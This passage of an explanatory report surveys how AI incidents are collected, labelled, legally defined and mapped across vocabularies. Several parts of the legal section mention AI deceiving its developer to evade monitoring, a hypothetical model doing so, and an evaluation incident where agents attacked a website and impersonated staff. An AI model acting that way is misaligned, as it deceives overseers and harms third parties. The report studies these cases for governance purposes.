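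Each transcript gets only one label per question, so if a failure has two causes, the label leaves one out. The taxonomy also covers much less than MIT's. An annotator can label what one agent did in one conversation, but no single transcript would reveal a concentration of power in a few companies, and this is not among the ten harms.

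## The case for building categories from recorded incidents

The hazard lists in the MIT repository record what their authors thought could go wrong. Other researchers prefer to build categories from recorded incidents, because some failures are hard to predict. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, mentions a facial recognition system that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a failure few committees would have thought to list.

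### The example of aviation

The argument comes from older safety fields such as health care, food safety and especially aviation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, so a manufacturer can correct a fault that has so far affected only a competitor's aircraft. Commercial flying became much safer over several decades, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) attributes much of the progress to shared records of this kind. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that McGregor founded on the same model. Much of the improvement came from better equipment and training, and accident records helped engineers and instructors decide what to improve.

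Aviation also has common categories. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains a taxonomy for reporting accidents, and a joint team from ICAO and the industry develops shared definitions. An investigator can therefore search many countries' records for one type of runway accident.

AI developers test their products before release, but mostly for failures they expect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that records from real use are needed to catch the rest. It cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Customers can report problems that engineers didn't set monitors to detect.

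The comparison with aviation is weaker on the quality of the evidence, because accident investigators have flight recorders and legal powers, while people who record AI incidents mostly have newspaper articles. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* examined nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that eight had reporting systems besides independent databases. It also cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft get reported, but the AI databases have no comparable estimate of their coverage.

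McGregor explains that companies rarely share their own incident records because a detailed account of how a product hurt someone can help lawyers suing the company as well as engineers. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits pending the outcome. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. That could make each company's products safer, but outsiders would still depend largely on the press for information about incidents.

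### Three collections of cases

The AI Incident Database has been public since November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, which in the database's terms means a source such as a news article or a court filing. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the collection. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give them five questions:

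- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Is the evidence adequate?

The third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If an ordinary password fault exposes data that a company had gathered to train a model, the answer is yes, and editors exclude the case. Under the fourth question, they also exclude routine breakdowns, even a chatbot failure that affects thousands of users, unless somebody suffers a real consequence. An invented legal citation qualifies once a lawyer files it in court, but not if the lawyer notices it in a draft.

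An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot swinging dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near harm, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually isn't, because its own safeguard worked. Dangers without a qualifying event go into a separate class called "issues". The Louisville finding about exam software and darker skin would probably be an issue, because Atherton and McGregor treat a statistical disparity as one until someone can identify the individual events behind it.

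The newest incident on the database's front page in mid-November 2026 was number 1828. The true total may be somewhat lower, because editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers. Two years earlier, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted just over 750 in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The editors added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026 and 148 in the three months to July, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. More harm, more press coverage or more hours of editing could explain the increase.

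The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also takes submissions from the public. Its definition covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. When Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared it with the AI Incident Database in *Why We Need to Know More*, AIAAIC gave only the year of a case, while the AI Incident Database had fields for start and end dates. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, criticise both for lacking a standard structure.

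The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead of submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily routine:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that concern AI.
2. A small language model removes groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
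3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. The same model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether they belong together.

The third step makes the label depend partly on how journalists wrote the story. If two out of three articles focus on what might have happened, an incident is labelled a hazard.

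In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, OECD figures show, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. It had listed about 17,629 two months earlier, so it was growing by about 23 a day. The monitor counts hazards too, and the OECD interprets that word broadly, so the larger total doesn't mean that it has found ten times as much harm. One hazard listed in September was a warning about threats from AI by China's minister of state security. An editor at the AI Incident Database would normally leave out such a speech because it is a general warning.

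### Labelling a bus accident

Collecting cases doesn't produce categories until somebody labels them. The AI Incident Database began with two main schemes, which ask different questions.

The AI Harm Framework, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, separates *tangible* harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from *intangible* harm, which people usually can't observe directly and often depends on a society's norms. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, and sorts both into categories such as physical safety, financial loss and human rights. The version in the database has 70 fields.

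The other scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), is for identifying technical causes. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) ask what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong inside it. The labeller marks each answer "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only likely, then links it to a passage in a report and explains the choice. GMF is probably the purest version of the idea that categories should come from incidents, because it has no fixed list of tags and labellers can create new ones when a case calls for them.

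Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database shows what a reader can learn from each scheme. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, an autonomous bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service and said it didn't yet know the cause. The table applies the two schemes' definitions to the city's notice.

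| Scheme | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | What type of harm? | Tangible: injury to passengers, damage to property |
| CSET | Did it occur? | Injury: no, a near miss. Damage: yes, if the bus or wall shows any |
| GMF | What was the goal? | Autonomous driving (known) |
| GMF | What was the method? | Detecting other vehicles (known), using a neural network (potential) |
| GMF | What failed? | Misjudging the space beside the road (potential) |

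A transport official deciding whether to allow another trial would learn from the CSET labels that passengers had been in danger. An engineer would want the last row, which is a guess. The bus detected the other vehicle, so that part of the system seems to have worked, but it's unclear from the notice whether the bus failed to detect the wall or detected it and steered badly.

Guesses like this are common. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor's team labelled, 51% of the labels were marked "potential". When reports leave out technical details, labellers check which methods and failures others have recorded for earlier incidents with the same goal. This is a sensible use of experience, but it can spread mistakes. If the first few labellers wrongly blame the sensors in bus accidents, later ones may do the same. Readers can at least see from the "potential" mark that the label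 is a guess and not a finding.

### Several schemes, none complete

The database now also hosts the MIT repository's two taxonomies. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database uses several schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people might classify the same incident differently. The schemes also serve different readers, as the bus accident shows. The database's *List of taxonomies* leaves contributors responsible for their own schemes.

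No scheme covers every case. In 2024, CSET's labels covered 214 incidents and GMF's covered 188, out of more than 750. Careful labelling takes skilled people a long time, and new cases keep arriving. Some cases also don't fit a scheme: GMF's labels describe technical failures, but a fraudster's deepfake video may come from software that worked as its makers intended. CSET meant its framework mainly to show what labelling could achieve. In its 2025 policy on new schemes, the AI Incident Database says it prefers those that contributors have already applied to all the relevant incidents. Neither CSET's nor GMF's labels had met that standard.

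If labellers chose the best-documented or most famous cases first, the labels could mislead anyone who uses them as statistics, because the share of car accidents among the labelled incidents, for example, could differ a good deal from their share in the whole database. Language models may be able to label the remaining incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses such models to classify the database's reports by five taxonomies, and a pilot study that compares eight models with expert reviewers.

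### What the law calls an incident

Legal definitions of an incident are usually narrower than those used by databases, because a company needs to know whether it has to notify a regulator, while a database editor can include a doubtful case and add a note.

The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident, which is not law, covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, property, communities or the environment. It may also be a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't is a "hazard".

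The EU's AI Act uses much of the same wording but sets a higher bar. A "serious incident" must lead to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third entry doesn't require the breach to be serious, so an exam-monitoring system that unlawfully disadvantaged students with darker skin could qualify without injuring anyone. Providers of high-risk systems have 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

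California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable "frontier" models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
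- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last entry requires no harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Oddly, the first entry doesn't cover the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt, although the theft may be at least as worrying as the deception.

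New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Lawmakers who want to catch problems early have reason to prefer the final text, because a model may evade its developer's monitoring long before anyone dies.

Two cases show how far the definitions differ. In Incident 8 of the AI Incident Database, Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights without hitting anyone. In the second case, which is hypothetical, a frontier model in ordinary use gives its developer false information to escape monitoring. The deception materially increases catastrophic risk, but nobody is hurt.

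| Definition | Cars run red lights | Model deceives its developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident, as a near harm; no duty to report | Probably an issue, or an incident if something outside the system prevented harm; no duty to report |
| AIAAIC | Arguably an incident; no duty to report | Arguably an incident if it becomes public; no duty to report |
| OECD | Hazard; no duty to report | Probably a hazard; no duty to report |
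| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident; no report required | Not a serious incident; no report required |
| California's SB 53 | No frontier model involved; no report required | Critical safety incident; report required |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, once the Act applies |

Road safety law may still require a report on the cars. Under the AI laws, though, a developer could have to report the deception to California but not to the EU.

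Small differences in the facts can determine whether an event meets a legal definition. In October 2026, while the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating publicly available frontier models, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. The AI Incident Database recorded this as Incident 1828. It probably isn't a critical safety incident under California law, because the agents deceived people at another organisation rather than the models' developers, and did so during an evaluation. A company that followed only the legal definition could reasonably omit it from its report, even though other testers would want to know about it.

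### The OECD's 29 criteria

A common reporting form could make records easier to combine even while the legal definitions differ. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria that governments and others can adopt. The 88 initial candidates came from four sources: the OECD's classification framework, its incidents monitor, its portal for product recalls and the AI Incident Database. Perset and colleagues kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 others that they considered essential.

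| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details | 9 | Title, date, country, supporting material |
| Harm | 4 | Severity, type, amount |
| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected, which rights |
| Economic context | 4 | Industry, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 1 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 3 | Link to the model or to several interacting systems |
| Task and output | 2 | What the system did, and its level of autonomy |
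| Other information | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

Only seven of the form's questions are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI was related to the event, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Severity runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so the form can record near misses as well as injuries. Many questions offer fixed answers plus "other", which allows for unforeseen cases.

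The short mandatory list makes it easier for a member of the public to file a report. But someone could file one and leave the fields for the date, country, product name and developer blank. An investigator would then have to search the descriptions to find out whether two reports concerned the same product. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, and a regulator that wants to trace repeated faults would have good reason to do so.

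The OECD's form asks early about causes, with choices such as direct cause, overreliance and human error. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the European Commission's draft form for serious incidents begins with open questions about what went wrong and leaves the definitive cause for the final report. That suits a company that has two days to report and may not yet know the cause. The OECD's fixed choices are easier to count, but a hurried reporter may pick one that an investigation later disproves.

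### What the press notices

Records drawn from the press over-represent harms that journalists can see. A bus hitting a wall is easier to report than a benefits system that wrongly turns down a few extra applicants each week, which may leave each of them with only a letter. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports are probably over-represented. Harm inside private organisations and harm to marginalised groups may be under-represented.

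News interest also changes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its cases into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage has risen for some, fallen for others and fluctuated for the rest. A falling share could mean that a problem is disappearing or that editors have lost interest in it. A taxonomy built from these cases could therefore include several categories for deepfakes but omit errors in benefits offices, which attract less attention.

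The editors ask colleagues to look at local outlets, regulators' notices and sources in other languages. They also warn researchers against treating the counts as rates. If one robotaxi company has ten recorded collisions in a million trips and another has five in 100,000, the second has half as many collisions but five times the rate. For most AI products, nobody outside the company knows the number of uses, so researchers can't calculate a rate.

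This is a fair defence of the database as an archive, but a weaker one of categories built from it, because some kinds of harm might be missing only because nobody reported them. An archive also cannot include a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. The "issues" in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's "hazards" partly meet this objection, but they do so by including predictions alongside recorded harm.

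### Categories that go out of date

A category tied to a technology can lose its meaning quickly. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme designed before transformers, in which most incidents would now fall under "other". Adding new categories solves that problem but makes years harder to compare. The latest edition of Atherton and McGregor's guide expands the vocabulary for AI agents and coding assistants. If editors label new cases with those terms but don't relabel similar old ones, a chart will show a sudden rise caused partly by the new labels.

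Pittaras and McGregor respond by keeping the tags open and fairly general, such as "clustering" rather than one particular clustering method. Goals also last longer than technologies, so "translation" is still a sensible label for software, as it was twenty years ago, whatever kind of model does the translating. For the older records, Atherton and McGregor recommend planned clean-up projects that keep a record of each change, and ask researchers to note the date of the data they use. Researchers can then at least check whether a trend began with a change in the world or in the vocabulary.

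### One failure, thousands of victims

Counting incidents is harder still when one system fails repeatedly. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families, and some children ended up in foster care. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the scandal, although each family's case could reasonably count as a separate incident. Paeth and colleagues note that the incident is also hard to date, because nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm to the families ended.

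Newer records have the same problem. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam in which a gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. It counts as one incident, as does the bus that hit a wall without hurting anyone. The OECD's monitor can instead overcount, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage is likely to become a separate event, so a long court case could add several entries for one original harm.

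The editors of the AI Incident Database have introduced "variants" for some of these cases, meaning separate events that involve the same system and have substantially similar causes and harms. If a translation program makes the same offensive mistake for a hundred users, editors can link the later cases to the first instead of writing a hundred full entries. A coordinated campaign can have one entry, with separate entries for events within it that have their own victims or consequences. Editors normally add a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry to the original entry.

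These rules make the archive easier to use, but they can't produce a single correct count. An engineer looking for faults to repair may want one entry for the translation mistake, however often it happened. A regulator deciding which fault to tackle first needs to know whether a fault affected one person or 20,000, and has to find that number inside the entry.

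## The case for several vocabularies linked by mappings

An engineer and a regulator may want different counts from the same incident archive, and they often need different words for the same product. An engineer repairing an exam-monitoring system thinks in terms of missed detections. A lawyer has to use the wording of the AI Act, because the vendor's duties depend on it and no standards committee can change it. A student mostly wants to know whether a person looked at the recording. Some researchers and standards bodies therefore think that each group should keep its own vocabulary and that experts should record which terms correspond.

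A set of such links, called a mapping, is easier to agree on than a merged vocabulary because nobody has to give up a definition. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings between NIST's risk framework and the separate AI guidance of Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

Linking every vocabulary directly to every other would take too much work. The 74 lists in the MIT repository would require 74 × 73 ÷ 2 = 2,701 mappings. If experts instead linked each list to one common reference, they would need only 74. NIST's collection takes this approach, using NIST's own framework as the common reference.

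### Tables with two columns

The simplest mapping is a table, which NIST calls a crosswalk. NIST hosts one, supplied by Microsoft, that links NIST's framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. It lists the relevant ISO clauses beside each outcome in the framework. Three rows show how much the quality of the match varies.

| Outcome in NIST's framework | ISO clauses |
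|---|---|
| Govern 2.2: staff and partners receive training in managing AI risks | Competence |
| Govern 1.7: the organisation has procedures for retiring AI systems safely | AI system operation and monitoring |
| Measure 2.11: the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | Assessing impact on individuals and groups; assessing societal impacts |

The match is close on training but poor on retirement, because watching a system while it runs is different from shutting it down. For example, a university that stops using its exam monitor still has to decide what to do with the recordings.

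The fairness row could mislead a buyer. A vendor could assess the impact on students by describing how a false flag might hurt them, without measuring error rates by skin tone. If a university asked for evidence on Measure 2.11, the vendor could follow the table and provide that assessment, even though it contained no figures.

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a NIST report on cybersecurity and privacy, explains that a crosswalk shows that two items are related but not how, so its users still have to read both documents. That is harder with ISO standards, which most readers have to buy.

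They recommend that people who make mappings state who the mapping is for and why those people need it, and choose a more informative type of link where they can. One group of link types comes from set theory and records whether an item is equal to another, a subset of it, a superset of it, or merely intersects with it. Another group records whether one item helps to achieve the other, and whether it is an example, an essential part or a precondition. If the fairness row had been labelled "intersects with", the university would have known to ask for the missing figures.

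A mapping can also be too coarse. NIST (2025) hosts a revised table, supplied by the American standards committee INCITS/AI, that maps ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk, to NIST's own framework. The table sorts the ISO clauses under only four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The clause on assessing likelihood appears under both Map and Measure, so a company that has followed it can't tell from the table which of NIST's detailed outcomes it has met. According to a note, ISO's clause on communication and consultation has no counterpart in the framework, but one of the framework's detailed outcomes, on collecting feedback from people outside the development team, is at least similar.

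### Statements that a computer can follow

Golpayegani and colleagues designed the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) so that people could describe a system in statements that software can search, whereas a program can't do much with a clause title. Each statement consists of two things and a named link between them, as in "Proctify – hasPurpose – detecting prohibited behaviour during a test". The terms have permanent web addresses, so two vendors who use the same term refer to the same definition.

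AIRO contains the general classes, or kinds of thing, and the researchers' separate taxonomy, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), contains more specific ones. For example, "purpose" is a class in AIRO, and "detecting prohibited behaviour during a test" is one of the purposes in VAIR.

Half of AIRO's main concepts describe how people use a system, and the other half describe risk. The *hasRisk* link connects the two halves. It can start from a whole system or from one component, so a vendor can link a fault to a face detector, for example, rather than to the whole product.

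On the risk side, Golpayegani and colleagues separate three things that everyday speech runs together. In the exam example, the entries might be:

- **Risk source:** something that can give rise to the risk, such as a set of training photographs with few darker faces. Hazards and threats are both types of risk source.
- **Consequence:** the direct outcome, such as a false alarm on the instructor's screen.
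- **Impact:** what that outcome does to people, society or the environment, such as an honest student losing exam time.

ISO's vocabulary defines "consequence" by its effect on objectives, usually an organisation's. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had objected that this misses the AI Act's main concern, the effect on people. Golpayegani and colleagues added "impact" to meet the objection. Separating the terms also shows where a safeguard works. Better photographs would address the source, a human check of each alarm would address the consequence, and extra time for the student would address the impact.

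### Proctify, statement by statement

The published code for the invented exam monitor is a list of such statements. The table gives the main ones in plain words, and its last column shows whether each value is a shared VAIR term or a name found only in Proctify's file.

| Link | Value | Name comes from |
|---|---|---|
| usesTechnique | Deep learning | VAIR |
| hasInput | Video of the student's face | Own file |
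| producesOutput | Alarm about suspicious behaviour | Own file |
| isProvidedBy | AIEduX, the invented vendor | Own file |
| isAppliedWithinDomain | Education | VAIR |
| hasPurpose | Detecting prohibited behaviour during a test | VAIR |
| hasCapability | Facial recognition | Own file |
| isDeployedBy | A university | Own file |
| hasAutomationLevel | Partial automation | VAIR |
| hasAISubject | Student | VAIR |
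| hasAISubject | Other occupant of the room | Own file |
| hasAIUser | Instructor | Own file |
| hasRisk | Inaccuracy for darker skin | Own file |
| hasRiskControl | Testing for bias | Own file |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to search many products at once. Another vendor might call the same fault "face-detection bias", and a search for Proctify's term would miss it unless both vendors had linked their terms to a shared one. VAIR offers few such terms. It has 44 risk sources, but only four consequences and five impacts. Golpayegani (2025) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, that her sources contained little about AI risks and that risks depend heavily on context. A regulator could therefore find every exam monitor more easily than every product that works badly on darker skin.

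### Finding a high-risk use

Proctify's purpose does have a shared name, so a program can compare it with the law. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023), in *To be high-risk, or not to be*, broke down the uses in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, into a few core concepts. There are five: domain, purpose, capability, deployer (the organisation that uses the system) and subject (the person it affects). In the thesis, the rule for exam monitoring has these conditions:

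1. The domain is education.
2. The purpose is monitoring or detecting prohibited behaviour during a test.
3. The capability can be anything.
4. The deployer is an educational or vocational training institution.
5. The subject is a student.

A short query extracts the five values from Proctify's description, and a rule-checking program compares them with the conditions. Proctify meets them all, provided that another statement declares the university to be an educational institution, since the program can't infer this. The doubtful label "facial recognition" doesn't affect the result, because any capability meets the condition. The rule has to check that at least one subject is a student. If it required every subject to be a student, the flatmate would prevent a match.

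The checking program normally reports errors in data. Golpayegani therefore wrote the rules in reverse, so that a description "fails" when the use is high-risk and the error message identifies the entry in Annex III. She tested each rule on one invented system that met the conditions and one that didn't. A free web version lets a user choose the five values from menus.

The same method works for an inspector's questions. One of Golpayegani's queries checks whether a system has any logging measure that addresses harm to the right to non-discrimination, and returns yes or no. A "no" means only that the system's description doesn't record one.

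A match with Annex III isn't conclusive either, because the five concepts don't cover the exemption for minor tasks. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a legal analysis that cites the same concepts, describes Annex III systems as "initially considered high risk". Golpayegani also warns that the result depends on describing the system correctly. A vendor who entered "video analysis" as Proctify's only purpose would get a falsely reassuring result.

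### Seven versions of one law

Golpayegani and colleagues began in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and revised their work through seven published versions, the last in July 2024. AIRO needed few changes, mostly to definitions. When lawmakers dropped a use from Annex III, the researchers kept its purpose in VAIR to make the vocabulary more complete, so VAIR can include purposes that the Act does not list.

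AIRO's developers also recorded the source of each definition they borrowed. When ISO replaced its old risk vocabulary with ISO 31073, they updated those references without having to redesign AIRO.

Golpayegani coded the high-risk rules for both an earlier draft of the Act and the final text, so a user can check the same description against either version. The Commission can add uses to Annex III. If officials had accurate descriptions of products already on the market, they could use this method to see which ones a proposed entry would cover.

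### Testing and adoption

The researchers tested AIRO and VAIR against lists of questions that a description should be able to answer, such as what a system is for and who provides it. They also ran programs to check for logical contradictions and common design faults. The design check flagged some links, including *hasRisk*, for not specifying what type of thing they can start from. The researchers had left these links open on purpose so that people could describe unusual cases, but this gives software fewer grounds for rejecting a badly built description.

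They also described Uber's face check for drivers and VioGén, two real systems. Some drivers lost their contracts because Uber's check repeatedly failed. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Together with Proctify, these examples show that the terms can describe different kinds of products. They are weak evidence that thousands of vendors could write usable descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that their set of examples was limited.

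The Data Privacy Vocabulary, a set of machine-readable terms that originally dealt with personal data, now also covers AI. The community group that maintains it at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, used concepts from AIRO and VAIR to create or expand four of the vocabulary's extensions. The exam vendor could then use one vocabulary for its duties under both privacy law and the AI Act.

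*EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (Golpayegani, 2026), the vocabulary's extension for the Act, is a good example of linked vocabularies. It keeps the Act's definition of risk word for word and records it as a more specific form of the vocabulary's general concept. Lawyers can rely on the legal wording, and other readers can see how it relates to their own definitions. The extension also has a term for high-risk systems, but the criteria that make a system high-risk are left for future work. The extension is a community report, not a W3C standard.

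By July 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues had analysed 121 works that cited their two original papers, though ten cited both, so there may be only 111 separate works. Of the works citing the AIRO paper, 22 reused the ontology itself. Eight reused VAIR. Mentions as related research were about twice as common as reuse, though a single work could count as both. IBM researchers built AIRO into a tool for managing AI risks, and a group at Nokia Bell Labs adopted the five concepts. Only two studies had used AIRO through the Data Privacy Vocabulary, and Golpayegani and colleagues name no regulator among the users. This uptake is respectable for academic work but far from making AIRO or VAIR a common language for oversight.

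The gaps in coverage are partly deliberate. VAIR was never meant to be exhaustive. AIRO has a class for general-purpose models, but the project covers only AI systems, because the Act sets up a different process for managing the risks of models. A vendor could record that its exam product contains a general chatbot model, but the ontologies would offer little help in describing the large-scale dangers of the model itself. They also lack terms for the activities involved in building and monitoring a system, so they can't be used to produce all the technical documentation the Act requires.

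### Errors that travel along links

Critics of linked vocabularies can object that small mismatches grow as people follow a chain of links. Scarfone and colleagues warn users not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. Suppose someone reasonably links IBM's "hallucination" to NIST's "confabulation", then links "confabulation" to AILuminate's "specialised advice" because a false medical answer fits both. A program that treated both links as equivalences would count a correct medical answer without a caution as a hallucination. A common reference makes such errors more likely, because any two vocabularies then connect through two links instead of one.

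Turning a law into code can introduce errors too. The Act's entry on exam monitoring covers tests "in the context of or within" educational institutions, but the coded rule requires the institution to be the deployer. If a university hired a testing company to run its exams, the company might be the deployer. The case would then not match the rule, although the Act might well apply.

Defenders reply that people can trace such errors if the vocabulary records its sources. The coded rule names its entry in Annex III, so a lawyer can compare the two and correct the rule for everyone who uses it. AIRO's definition of "consequence" cites ISO 31073 but replaces ISO's word "event" with "risk". A reader who follows the reference can see the change and decide whether it matters.

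The Microsoft table is much less helpful. It titles ISO's clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. The second is evidently a mistake, but the table doesn't explain its matches, so a reader can't tell whether the number or the title is wrong.

Recorded sources answer the objection well where they exist. But only 19 of AIRO's 56 classes take their definitions from laws or standards, and another ten come from existing ontologies. AIRO's researchers apparently defined most of the rest themselves. Some publishers also keep useful details private. Eticas, which audits AI systems, publishes a machine-readable risk taxonomy with links to 14 outside frameworks, but the public version omits how close each match is, and the citations for individual links are only in an internal version.

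## The case that fixed labels hide unnamed behaviour

A mapping between two vocabularies doesn't help with a behaviour that neither names. Critics of fixed labels think that such behaviour may do more damage than any hazard on the lists, and that a good score on those hazards discourages people from looking for it.

A test based on a fixed list of hazards could miss most of a chatbot's failures. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, and the hazards on its developer's test list arise in 0.1% of them, or 1,000. The chatbot handles 99% of those well, which leaves 10 failures. Suppose it also behaves harmfully in 0.5% of all conversations in a way that nobody has tested for, which adds 5,000 failures. The developer can still truthfully publish a score of 99%, although the test covers only 10 of the 5,010 failures.

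If the untested behaviour occurred once in a million conversations, the score would be a fair guide to the chatbot's failures. But a reader who sees only "99%" can't tell how often that behaviour occurs.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend a similar calculation for named hazards: multiply the failure rate in tests by how often the hazard comes up in real use. They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, which refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so their estimated rate of failures was about six times as high, despite the similar test scores. Nobody can do this calculation for an untested behaviour, because both numbers are missing.

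### What a classification leaves out

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied how people build and use classifications of diseases, race and nursing work. An ideal classification would follow consistent principles, put each case in exactly one category and cover everything in its field. They found no working system that did all this, and doubted that any could. Some gaps are deliberate. A developer may prefer not to record a new species on valuable land, and an office may find an odd case too expensive to add to its records.

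Gaps matter because organisations pay for and plan around what their records count. Nurses spend much of their time calming and educating patients, but hospital records had no entries for this work. One nurse told Bowker and Star, "I am not a bed!", because the cost of nursing was included in the price of the room.

Fixed categories can also hide people who don't fit them. In the early years of AIDS, health agencies associated the disease mainly with gay men. According to Star's *Residual Categories* (2010), puzzling cases among others, such as health care workers and people who had received blood transfusions, stayed uncategorised for several years.

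A defender of lists can answer that a complete list would be unusable. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death had about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations on a death certificate. Instructions for all of them would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. The nurses' solution was also a list. A team at the University of Iowa drew up 336 named nursing tasks, including "cough enhancement", so that hospitals could see and compare the work. Bowker and Star themselves regard classification as unavoidable, and argue only against treating a list as complete.

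### What a test of "fair" measures

No instrument measures a system's safety or fairness directly, the way a ruler measures height. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call such properties *constructs* in *Measurement and Fairness*. People have to infer them from things they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions. If an assumption is wrong, the label is wrong too, even if the arithmetic is careful.

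One example is software that American health systems use to pick out the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Many versions use predicted cost to identify the patients with the greatest needs. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

People also mean different things by a word such as "fair". The program COMPAS estimates whether a defendant in the American justice system will reoffend. An investigation found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Researchers then showed that such a program can't meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

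| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| Get a high-risk rating | 50 | 25 |
| Get that rating and reoffend | 40 (80% of those rated high) | 20 (80% of those rated high) |
| Get that rating but don't reoffend | 10 (25% of the 40 who don't reoffend) | 5 (7% of the 70 who don't reoffend) |

A high rating is right 80% of the time in both groups, so the program is fair by Northpointe's standard. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than three times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a dispute about values that looks mathematical. They fear that a "fair" label will lead organisations to adopt a system without examining it.

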